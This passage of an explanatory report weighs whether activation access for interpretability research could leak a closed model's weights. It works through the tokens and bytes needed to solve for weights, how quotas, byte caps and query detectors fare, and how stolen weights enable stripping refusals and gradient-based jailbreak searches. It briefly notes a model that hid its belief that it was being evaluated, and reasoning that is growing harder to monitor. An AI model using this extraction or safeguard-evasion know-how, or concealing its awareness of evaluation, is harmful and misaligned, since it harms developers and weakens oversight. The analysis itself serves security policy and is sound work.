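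If the interface returns full logits, a researcher who can write to the residual stream but not read it may still be able to recover a layer. By writing d independent final vectors and reading the logits, the researcher can solve for W_U. The logits then give the direction of any final vector, but not its length, because of the final normalisation. Suppose the researcher next writes (1, 0) to the stream before the last MLP, the MLP adds an unknown vector f, and the logits show that the sum points along (1, 1). After normalisation, writing (3, 0) gives the MLP the same input, so it adds the same f, but now the sum points along (2, 1). Only f = (1, 2) fits both directions. This works only for the last MLP, because earlier MLPs have other layers between them and the logits.

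## How many tokens and bytes would recovery take?

With component-level access, 28,672 tokens, about the length of a novella, provide enough equations to solve for every attention and MLP matrix in a model the size of Llama 3 70B. With residual-only access, the minimum is three times as many, or 86,016 tokens. In either case, the necessary readings take up about as many bytes as the weights they reveal. These numbers are calculated from the shapes of the matrices, and nobody appears to have tested them on a real model.

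### A model with 70 billion weights

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 70B model has 80 layers, a width d of 8,192, m = 28,672 neurons in each MLP, 64 query heads, and 8 key-value heads. Each head is 128 wide, according to *LIMINAL* (2025). The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, which *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) rounds to 128,000.

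Each of the three MLP matrices has 235 million weights (8,192 × 28,672). W_Q and W_O have 67 million each, while W_K and W_V have 8.4 million each because they have 8 heads instead of 64.

| Matrices | Weights per layer | Weights in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_gate, W_up, W_down | 705 million | 56.4 billion | 80% |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | 151 million | 12.1 billion | 17% |
| Embedding and unembedding | none | 2.1 billion | 3% |

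Normalisation gains add about 1.3 million more. The total is 70.6 billion weights, or 141 GB at 16 bits each.

### Tokens with component-level access

Each component-level reading gives a linear equation in the weights, so recovering a matrix takes as many independent tokens as the matrix has inputs. W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate and W_up all take the residual stream as input, so they need 8,192 tokens. W_O also needs 8,192, because its input comes from 64 heads that are each 128 wide. W_down needs 28,672.

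The number of layers doesn't affect the token count, because every token passes through all 80 layers and a reader who records everything can use the same text for each. Only the embedding matrix needs more tokens, one for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries.

With twice the minimum number of tokens, solving for all the attention and MLP matrices takes roughly 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which one data-centre GPU can do in under an hour.

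### The minimum for the residual stream

With residual-only access, each token gives 8,192 equations, and an MLP with m neurons needs at least 3m tokens before there are as many equations as unknowns. For the 70B model, that is 86,016 tokens.

Each neuron's row of W_up can be rescaled against its column of W_down, which lowers this count by only three tokens. The same calculation for an attention sublayer gives 18,432 tokens.

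Recovery requires at least this many tokens, but they may not be enough. Some equations may repeat others, and nonlinear equations can have several solutions even when there are as many independent equations as unknowns. For example, w² = 4 is one equation in one unknown, but both 2 and −2 solve it. Even if the solution is unique, it may be impractical to compute.

Published attacks have needed more than the minimum, sometimes far more. Hasan and Vassilev calculated in a similar way that their attack on small image classifiers needed at least five tables of second derivatives. With four tables, they recovered none of the neurons' directions closely. With eight, they recovered many of them, but imperfectly. The method worked well only with 16.

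The gap between the minimum and actual number of queries was much wider for a larger MLP. In their longest runs on Qwen3-0.6B, Shi and Fu recovered the weights for all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. Counting equations gives a minimum of 52,224 queries, and they used 28.5 million, about 550 times as many. The simplest version of their method would take about 1.9 billion queries for one MLP of the 70B model. A shortcut they found cut the count for Qwen, before the final refinement, about fifteenfold, and it might save more on a wider model. All of these queries require write access.

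The two levels of access differ by a factor of three in the minimum data they need, but by far more in the difficulty of the computation. One training pass over 86,016 tokens would take the same GPU less than a minute, so machine time is not the main obstacle to a nonlinear search for an MLP's 705 million weights. But nobody knows how many passes the search would need, or whether it would find the right weights.

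### Readings as large as the weights

To solve for W_gate, a reader needs 8,192 pre-activation vectors with 28,672 entries each. That is 235 million numbers, or 470 MB at 16 bits. W_gate is the same size, with 28,672 rows of 8,192 numbers. The sizes match for every matrix in the table because recovery takes one token per input, and each token gives one reading per output.

The reader also needs the inputs, which add 134 MB for W_gate. A reader who has recovered the earlier layers could compute the inputs instead of downloading them, though errors from those layers would carry over. Likewise, a reader who has W_gate and W_up can compute the neuron activations and needs only the MLP's outputs to solve for W_down.

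A cleverer method would still need nearly as much data. An interface that returns 10 bits in total has only 1,024 possible sets of replies, too few to single out one matrix among 2,000 candidates. Likewise, recovering 470 MB of unpredictable weights takes about 470 MB of replies. This limit applies to every kind of access, including gradients and write access.

The minimum for recovery applies to bytes rather than tokens. Suppose a neuron's weights are 2 and 3, and the attacker knows that both are single digits. If the attacker sets the input to (1, 10), the pre-activation is 2 + 30 = 32, which reveals both weights from one token. An interface that returned many digits could therefore leak more than one weight per reading, but the attacker would still have to download all the digits.

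The attacker can save some bytes by accepting a less exact copy. Large models often still work well with weights rounded to 4 bits, and at that precision W_gate takes up 117 MB and the whole model 35 GB. The saving is far larger if the attacker already knows most of the information in the weights. Suppose a company had fine-tuned a public model by adding a matrix of rank 16 to W_gate. The secret part would then consist of 16 × (8,192 + 28,672) numbers, or 1.2 MB, which the attacker could extract under a byte limit that would protect a model trained from scratch.

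### Rounding

Rounding does the most damage along directions in which the inputs barely vary, and with exactly 8,192 tokens there are bound to be some. The remedy is to collect more tokens. For inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, a standard result for least squares gives the typical error of the recovered matrix when it predicts a new pre-activation:

```
prediction error ≈ e × √(d / (N − d))
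```

Here e is the typical rounding error in one reading and N is the number of tokens. With 16,384 tokens, twice the minimum, the prediction error about equals the rounding error. Making the prediction error ten times smaller takes about 827,000 tokens.

BF16 keeps 8 significant bits, so it changes a reading by at most about 0.4%. Matching that accuracy is usually enough for a working copy, so rounding roughly doubles the number of tokens needed. If a provider returned readings in a common 8-bit format that keeps only 4 significant bits, the rounding errors would be 16 times larger, and N − d would have to be 256 (16²) times larger to compensate. The attacker would then need 2.1 million tokens, which is still a small dataset, and about 60 GB of readings for W_gate alone, instead of 0.9 GB.

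### Correlated inputs

The formula does not depend on how correlated the inputs are, as long as the copy is used on the same kind of text. Correlation matters only for exact recovery and for copies that have to work on unusual text.

The number of tokens needed depends on how much the inputs vary in the directions where they vary least. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, using 10 million activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Every direction of the residual stream had at least 1% of the spread of the direction that varied most. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tokens, so finding the weights along a direction with 1% of the spread takes 10,000 times as many tokens as finding them equally accurately along the direction that varies most.

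In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that the stream's variance is much more concentrated. A single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of it in the middle layers of ten models, including Llama 3.1 70B. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme magnitude. In Llama 3.1 8B, these occur mainly at the first token of each text, and dropping that token cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. An attacker could easily do the same. In Qwen2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token, so the attacker would also have to screen out other tokens or collect more text.

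Attention outputs are concentrated in fewer directions. Wang and colleagues found that only 74.7% of the directions had a spread above 1% of the largest, and 1% is about the resolution of BF16. If the 70B model is similar, each token supplies about 6,100 usable equations for an attention sublayer instead of 8,192, and the residual-only minimum rises from 18,432 to about 24,700 tokens.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the queries, keys and values of Llama 70B have a low stable rank in every layer. Stable rank is the ratio of the total spread to the spread along the strongest direction, so a single dominant direction is enough to make it low. Queries, keys and values are the outputs of W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the number of tokens needed to recover these matrices depends on their inputs, so the low stable rank doesn't raise it.

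### Rarely active neurons

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a gated MLP's smallest values they could set to zero while a model kept 99% of its accuracy. They could generally zero more values in larger models, and they could zero more of the neuron activations than of the MLP's other internal values. A 70B model therefore probably has many neurons that contribute little on most tokens.

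Sparse activation doesn't affect the recovery of W_gate and W_up if the interface shows both projections, because an inactive neuron still has ordinary pre-activations, but it does increase the number of tokens needed to recover W_down. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and almost zero on the rest, recovering its column takes about 10,000 times as many tokens as recovering the column of a neuron that is always active. The attacker can avoid most of these extra tokens by finding text that activates the neuron, or by setting its activation directly if the interface allows writing to activations.

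Inactive neurons are harder to deal with from outside the MLP. Hasan and Vassilev note that a neuron with no curvature at the chosen input does not appear in any second derivative measured there, however many outputs the attacker combines. The attacker has to repeat the whole measurement at another input.

### How much data researchers collect

Ordinary interpretability research uses far more activations than these minimums. Much of the data goes into training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), at the low end, takes one activation from each text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains autoencoders on medical text only. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses a broad mix of chats and web text, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept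 Manifolds?* (2026) uses the same number of tokens for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, has the largest number in the table.

The last column shows how much space the same number of activations would take at the 70B model's width and 16 bits.

| Study | Activations per autoencoder | Multiple of 86,016 | Size at width 8,192 |
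|---|---|---|---|
| *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* | 206,000 | 2.4 | 3.4 GB |
| Delisle and Tan | 5 million | 58 | 82 GB |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | 49 million | 570 | 800 GB |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | 500 million | 5,800 | 8.2 TB |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 4 to 16 billion | 47,000 to 186,000 | 66 to 262 TB |

Gemma Scope's activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters and reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly two million times the size of the largest model's weights.

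Even a large dataset may not be enough to recover a layer, and most of these studies read the stream at only one place. Other projects collect a sublayer's input and output together. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on the normalised input and the output of every MLP. Recovering an MLP from its summed output requires these same pairs. They also read the heads' results, the MLP's output and the stream in every layer. On a Llama-style model, subtracting the MLP's output from the stream after it gives the stream before it, so these three readings are enough to solve for W_O in every layer after the first. W_O makes up 7.6% of the 70B model.

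### Token quotas and byte caps

A token quota can't separate research from extraction when users have component-level access. To prevent full recovery of the matrices that read the stream, the quota would have to stay below 8,192 tokens. That would allow close study of a few dozen short prompts but rule out every study in the table. The quota would also have to cover all users together for as long as the model stays secret, since users can pool their readings.

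Staying below the threshold gives some protection. With 4,096 tokens, a reader learns how a matrix acts on only half of its input directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues had to keep 96.9% of the stream's directions to undo 99% of the damage caused by removing the stream entirely. A copy that is accurate for only half of the directions would probably perform poorly.

With residual-only access, a quota below 86,016 tokens would prevent anyone without prior knowledge of an MLP's weights from recovering them exactly, and would also rule out training most sparse autoencoders. With a higher quota, the main protection would be the difficulty of the nonlinear search.

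A byte cap limits the leak whatever method the attacker uses. If a provider released no more than 1 GB of readings in total, an attacker could learn at most 0.7% of the model's 16-bit weights, or 2.8% of a 4-bit copy. They could still recover a whole matrix, since recovering W_gate in one layer takes about 600 MB, including the inputs.

With 1 GB of activations, researchers could study how the model processes a few prompts, since that holds one reading per neuron in every layer for about 220 tokens. Alternatively, 1 GB holds 61,000 stream vectors from a single layer, less than a third of what the smallest study in the table used. Training an autoencoder on 500 million activations would take 8.2 TB, or 58 times the size of the entire model. A cap loose enough to let researchers download that much would no longer protect the weights, so bulk research is compatible with a strict cap only if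 the activations stay with the provider.

Shi and Fu suggest that providers could also limit query rates and look for suspicious patterns, such as inputs that come in opposite pairs or differ by tiny steps, but they did not test either measure. Such monitoring might catch an attack like theirs, which relies on chosen inputs. But someone with component-level access can recover the matrices from ordinary text, so their queries would look like any other researcher's.

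## What harm could leaked weights do?

A full copy of a closed model would let its holder run it, fine-tune it and search it for weaknesses without the developer's safeguards. Smaller leaks are much less useful, and nobody appears to have shown a practical use for one matrix or a handful of neurons. Competitors can already train imitations on the text a model generates, so leaked weights add harm only if they let someone do more than those imitations allow.

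### The design of the model

Carlini and colleagues note that a model's width often correlates with its total number of weights. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and about 0.86 billion weights in each layer. A closed model with the same width and proportions would have about 68 billion weights if it had 80 layers and 103 billion if it had 120. Knowing only the width narrows down a model's size but doesn't determine it, and a mixture-of-experts design would widen the range further.

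Knowing a model's rough size helps a competitor estimate its training and running costs. OpenAI thought this worth protecting, since it asked the group to withhold the widths of two gpt-3.5-turbo models. The group saw no harm in publishing the widths of deprecated models. There seems to be no published case of a competitor profiting from a leaked width.

A component-level interface reveals more of the design because it needs a hook point for each step of the computation. If a developer had invented an attention layer that halved training costs, competitors could learn what to build from the hook points and use the idea without any of the weights. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave competition and safety as reasons for keeping such details secret. Carlini and colleagues explain the safety reason by saying that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. The developer of a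 closed model with an ordinary design has less to lose, since Meta and others publish their architectures in full.

### One matrix, a few neurons or half the layers

Carlini and colleagues suggest two possible uses for a stolen unembedding matrix, both of which they left for others to test. The matrix might strengthen other attacks on the same model. An attacker could also check whether the matrix changes when a customer fine-tunes the model, which would reveal something about how the provider's fine-tuning service works.

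A few neurons are even less useful to a thief. The gate weights of ten neurons in the 70B model are 81,920 numbers out of 70.6 billion. They would be meaningless in a separately trained model, because they are expressed in the coordinates of the original model's residual stream.

The closest thing to a test of larger fragments is a model-compression experiment in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), which presents a tool for recording activations. The researchers fine-tuned the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings. They built smaller models, called students, from exact copies of some of its layers. The full model scored 77%, and guessing scores 25%. The table gives the students' accuracy.

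| Layers copied | No further training | Trained on the task alone | Trained with the full model's logits | Trained with its logits and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 36 | 26.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | 36.2% |
| 18 of 36 | 26.5% | 43.0% | 52.2% | 55.1% |
| 24 of 36 | 41.8% | 57.2% | 62.8% | 64.8% |

Half the layers, copied without error, did hardly better than guessing. Training made them useful again, but no student model in the comparison started from random weights, so the results do not show how much training a thief would save by starting with half a model.

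Limiting each researcher to a few layers therefore protects most of the model's value only if researchers cannot combine their results. Ten groups with access to eight layers each could assemble all 80 layers of the 70B model.

### A working copy of the model

Most obviously, a thief with a full copy of the weights would avoid the cost of training. By a standard estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training 70.6 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used for Llama 3, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single data-centre GPU doing 400 trillion operations per second would need 500 years. The same GPU could solve for the attention and MLP matrices from component-level readings in less than an hour. The thief would also avoid the cost of collecting data, running failed experiments and training the model to be a useful assistant.

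A full copy would also free its holder from most of the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also use classifiers, identity checks and account bans, which the provider enforces on its own servers. A copy of the weights would include the trained refusals but none of these other safeguards. The holder could weaken the refusals by fine-tuning, as users of open-weight models already do.

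Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) contains evidence that safeguards hinder capable attackers. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to harvest hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards. With Fable's weights, they could have run the model on their own machines and tried to remove its refusals for as long as they liked.

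Weights also make it easier to find prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Suppose an attacker wants to add 20 tokens to a forbidden request so that the model complies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change one of the 20. The weights let the attacker compute a gradient, which estimates in one pass how each change would affect the probability of a compliant answer, and then test only the most promising changes. With only a text interface, the attacker would have to try changes one by one.

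A functional copy of the model is enough to run a gradient-based search for prompts that get past its refusals. A prompt that works on the copy should get past the original model's refusals too, though the provider's external classifiers might catch it. The provider would not see the failed attempts, because they would run on the copy. An attacker could run the same search on a distilled imitation, but the imitation might react differently from the original. The unembedding matrix alone is not enough, since the gradient has to pass through every layer to reach the input tokens.

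An interface can help with this search even if it leaks no weights. If it returned gradients with respect to the input, an attacker could use them directly. With activations alone, the attacker could monitor a neuron that is active during refusals and keep the changes to the input that reduce its activation.

### What distillation already achieves

Carlini and colleagues' 2024 paper left open whether attacks that recover weights threaten developers more than distillation already does. Distillation has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese developers, who used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven developers. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million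 a day, and 23 million over the same months to Moonshot.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and state that it significantly shortens development and lowers training costs. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

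It is harder to establish how much the campaigns improved the resulting models. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures. Just Security points out that outsiders can hardly measure such gains. They probably vary with the skill being copied and the competence of the company copying it.

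Benchmarks give a rough upper limit. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American think tank SCSP, puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Moonshot therefore came within 5 points of one of Anthropic's best models without having Anthropic's weights. For comparison, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 that November. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of a company's own engineering, which may account for most of Kimi K3's performance.

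Controlled experiments can measure the effect properly, but only on a small scale. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of copying Llama 3.3 70B from its text output. Each method trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the 70B model's answers to 1,000 queries. The copies averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. It is unclear how much the copying added, because the 8B model was already a capable assistant and the main comparison lists no score for it before training or for the 70B model.

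The copies' wording was also rather unlike the original's. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the closest copy reached 0.35. The method with the lowest score, 0.07, was among the best on the tests, because it trained only on the extracted answers. Collecting more text did not reliably help. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 left the simplest method's accuracy about the same and made two others worse. Even 10,000 queries is far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, so these results describe a cheap attempt by one person better than a campaign by a large company.

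### What exact recovery would add

For a large developer that is already distilling a closed model, stolen weights would save time, close any remaining gap with the original, and include skills the developer never thought to ask about. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic found that a distilled model can help its users reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested text contains little about those subjects. It also found that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. A rival can therefore obtain a dangerous model without those safeguards through distillation alone.

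Stolen weights would make a bigger difference to someone who could not distil a frontier model. Distillation on Alibaba's scale takes thousands of accounts, a strong model to train and a large cluster to train it on. Someone with stolen weights needs only enough hardware to run the model, and a 70-billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits fits in 35 GB of memory. The strongest closed models are probably much larger, so most individuals would be unable to run them, but a criminal group with money to rent servers could.

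Leaked weights would also matter more for models that the public cannot use. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Interpretability researchers have good reason to want access to such models, because the behaviour of the most capable systems matters most. If component-level access leaked the weights of one, a copier would gain something they could not get from any amount of the public models' text.

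Carlini and colleagues ask whether exact weight recovery is a greater threat than distillation, and the answer depends on how much leaks and to whom. Distillation is clearly a greater threat than the leak of the single matrix they stole. Exact recovery of a complete model would be worse than distillation, though the difference is smaller if the model leaks to a rich competitor than to anyone else.

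### Copying from activations without solving for weights

Activations might also help someone copy a model without solving equations for its weights, by training a second model (the student) to imitate it. They could be better training material than text, as logits already are. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) explains that text gives the student only the token that the original model produced, while logits give the probability of every token it could have produced.

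In the HellaSwag experiment above, using hidden states as well as logits raised accuracy by another 2 to 3 percentage points. An outsider might not get the same gain, because those students were made of the original's layers, so their hidden states had the right width and started out in the same coordinates.

Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, tested a case closer to an outsider's, in which the student models started from random weights. They trained students with 123 million and 735 million weights to reproduce the middle layer of a 3.4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, using a small extra network to translate between the different widths, and gave every method the same amount of computation. Training on the middle layer and the logits together worked about as well as training on the logits alone. Training on the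 middle layer first and the logits afterwards made the students slightly better at predicting text than training on the logits alone, whenever both methods used the same settings, but gave no consistent improvement on reading and reasoning tests.

They used only one layer, and more layers may help. In *DistillLens* (2026), a GPT-2 student with 120 million weights learned from a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion. The method uses the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to estimate which token the model favours at that point. Matching these intermediate predictions at five layers raised the student's score from 17.56 to 21.12. To use this method, an outsider would first have to recover the unembedding matrix.

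Another approach uses hidden states to improve the training labels. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) trains a small classifier on the original model's hidden states, then trains the student on the classifier's predictions. This can help when the original model's hidden states contain the right answer but its output is wrong.

None of these 2026 experiments trained a student on attention patterns or individual neurons. Guigon and colleagues mention earlier methods that matched attention maps, but most of that work used smaller models that encode text instead of generating it. It is therefore unclear whether component-level access would help distillation more than residual-only access does. So far, the measured gains from hidden states range from nothing to a few points.

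Someone with component-level access has even less reason to take this route, because they could solve for the weights with far less data. Guigon and colleagues trained on about 150 billion tokens. Storing one middle-layer vector for each token at 16 bits would take 768 TB, more than 100,000 times the size of the model they were copying.

Activations could also leak the model's hidden reasoning, which would be more valuable to a copier. Several developers no longer show the full text that their models write before answering, partly to hinder distillation. Anthropic's interface instead returns a coded reference to Claude's reasoning. Other companies clearly value this kind of reasoning, since they have gone to considerable trouble to get it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved Anthropic's coded references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. In ten days, Zhipu ran 770,609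 exchanges through a system for cleaning up captured reasoning.

Residual-only access would expose a model's hidden reasoning to anyone who has collected the embedding matrix, because they can turn the activations at the start of the residual stream back into the exact text. A provider that hides its model's reasoning would have to withhold at least these activations wherever the model is reasoning. Researchers would then lose access to some of the most interesting text a model produces.

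### How far time and vetting reduce the risk

A stolen model loses much of its commercial value when a better one comes out, and a company that wants to compete at the frontier has little use for last year's weights. While MiniMax, another Chinese developer, was distilling an older Anthropic model, Anthropic released a new one, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

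Someone who wants to cause harm may care less about how new a stolen model is than about whether it can do the job. A model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after its successor is released, although the software it can attack may have been patched by then. Zhipu's return to Opus 4.6 also suggests that an older model can be more useful than a newer one if its safeguards are weaker.

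A better argument for allowing activation access is that only a small number of researchers would get it. Diao, Gai and colleagues point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) that a provider can fairly easily detect and restrict one account that collects a lot of data quickly. An opponent who spreads the work over hundreds of normal-looking accounts is harder to stop. In a research programme with 50 named groups, such an opponent would have far fewer accounts to hide among, and the provider could also vet the groups and require contracts.

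Fraud and theft can still affect named groups, however. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The services that resell access to Claude also use login keys stolen from legitimate companies. Someone who stole an honest researcher's key could leak as much as a dishonest researcher could.

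Monitoring the text that researchers send would not help much either. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested a detector that compares batches of 1,500 queries with a provider's normal traffic. It caught every batch that consisted entirely of queries from a known extraction method, and raised false alarms on only 0.3% of normal batches. When extraction queries made up 5% of a batch, it caught 59% of those batches. The detector works because extraction queries differ on average from ordinary ones. Recovering weights from component-level readings needs no unusual queries, so the detector would not catch it.

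Developers can respond to distillation while it is happening, which is another reason to treat a full set of weights differently from text. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, started summarising Claude's reasoning and built classifiers to block suspicious requests, all of which reduce what a copier can collect from then on. After a full leak, the developer cannot add safeguards to the copy, ban the people who use it or delete files that others have already shared.

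## Which research needs heads and neurons?

Most interpretability research on closed models probably doesn't need access to individual heads and neurons. The tools that developers now use to look for hidden reasoning mostly read the residual stream, and researchers can study many questions about heads and neurons on open models. The main loss would be research into how a particular closed model carries out a computation.

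The case for residual-only access came up in October 2025, in a forum discussion of *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*. The post is about Tinker, an interface from Thinking Machines that lets researchers fine-tune open models without handling the weights. The post argues that AI companies could move most of their own research to similar interfaces, which would make it harder for an employee or an AI agent to steal a model. It names interpretability as the main exception.

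One commenter replied that "a significant majority of frontier model interp would be possible" if researchers could record the residual stream and add to it, "even just at one layer". The commenter thought that recording a lot of the stream might leak weights, but that extracting them would take a lot of work. According to another comment, researchers had largely given up complicated patching of attention patterns and now worked almost entirely with the stream. Someone also suggested going through the most important techniques and checking which ones an interface could support.

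### The least access each method needs

The table gives the least access a researcher needs to apply each method, assuming that any tool it relies on already exists.

| Method | What the researcher does | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a small classifier to detect a concept in an activation | Read the stream at one layer |
| Steering | Adds a vector to change the model's behaviour | Write to the stream at one layer |
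| Sparse autoencoder on the stream | Rewrites each vector as a sum of a few learned directions | Read the stream at one layer |
| Activation-to-text tool | Turns an activation into words | Read the stream at one layer |
| Transcoder | Predicts an MLP's output from its input | Read the stream before and after the MLP |
| Patching a whole sublayer | Copies a sublayer's output from one run into another | Read and write the stream around the sublayer |
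| Attention-pattern analysis | Checks which tokens a head attends to | Read the head's pattern |
| Head ablation | Removes one head's output and measures the effect | Write the head's output |
| Path patching between heads | Changes what one head passes to another, and nothing else | Read and write individual heads |
| Neuron description | Summarises the texts that activate a neuron | Read the neuron's activation |
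| Neuron circuit | Traces influence from neuron to neuron | Read neurons and compute gradients |
| Weight analysis | Compares directions inside a head's or neuron's matrices | The weights |

Transcoders describe what happens inside a layer, but they need only the MLP's input and output, and both can be obtained from the residual stream without component-level access. The normalisation gains can stay secret because the transcoder can learn them as part of its own first matrix. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, points out that, unlike sparse autoencoders, they let researchers trace influence through an MLP.

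Researchers can also do some path patching using only the residual stream. Suppose an attention sublayer adds 5 to one entry of the stream on one prompt and 2 on another, and a researcher wants to know how much this difference affects a later MLP. The researcher runs the first prompt, subtracts 3 from that entry just before the MLP and adds 3 back just after it. The MLP then responds as if attention had added 2, while the later layers still receive the original 5. But if 64 heads together produced the 5, the researcher can't tell from this experiment which heads mattered.

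Access to the commenter's "one layer" is enough for the first four rows of the table, but not for most work on how a model computes something. A sparse autoencoder at layer 40 may show that the model has represented Texas by that point, but finding out how that representation was computed requires readings from earlier layers. A researcher who can read and write the residual stream around every sublayer could do everything in the first six rows.

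### What developers use on their own models

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards methods that fit the commenter's description. Google DeepMind's team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models and now picks problems that bear directly on safety, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet realises that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

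A year later, Anthropic's team also moved away from its aim of a full account of a model's mechanisms, built up from interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier than explaining mechanisms in full. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

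One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The first turns a vector from the residual stream into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers train the pair together by reinforcement learning, so the first model learns to write descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the vector. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

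Using a natural language autoencoder requires only one vector from the residual stream, but building one requires the model's weights, because both of its models start as copies of the model under study. Outsiders couldn't make those copies, so the developer would have to build the autoencoder itself or let outsiders fine-tune the copies on its machines.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is another Anthropic tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. If raising one entry of an early vector by 0.1 raises an entry of a later vector by 0.3, the corresponding number in the table is 3. The lens averages such tables over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each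 cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so applying it requires only the residual stream.

Fitting the lens normally takes backward passes through the model to compute gradients. A researcher with write access could instead estimate the gradients by nudging one entry of the stream at a time and measuring the change further on. At a width of 8,192, a full table takes 8,192 nudges, about the same as the number of backward passes it would need. In a model that runs at 16 bits, rounding would swamp very small nudges. Simple nudges also cannot reproduce the modified backward pass that the J++ lens borrows from the R-lens, an earlier improvement.

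Researchers are still working out how far to trust these readouts. One of Nanda's recent posts introduces WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions in 27 families that tests how well activation-to-text tools recover the intermediate values in a model's reasoning.

The commenter was therefore largely right about using today's tools, but building the most advanced ones would take more than permission to record and add to the residual stream. The moves at Google DeepMind and Anthropic are also weaker evidence than they look, because both teams work for companies that hold the weights. Unlike an outsider with residual-only access, they can examine heads and neurons whenever the residual stream isn't enough to answer a question.

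### A head that attends to the odd one out

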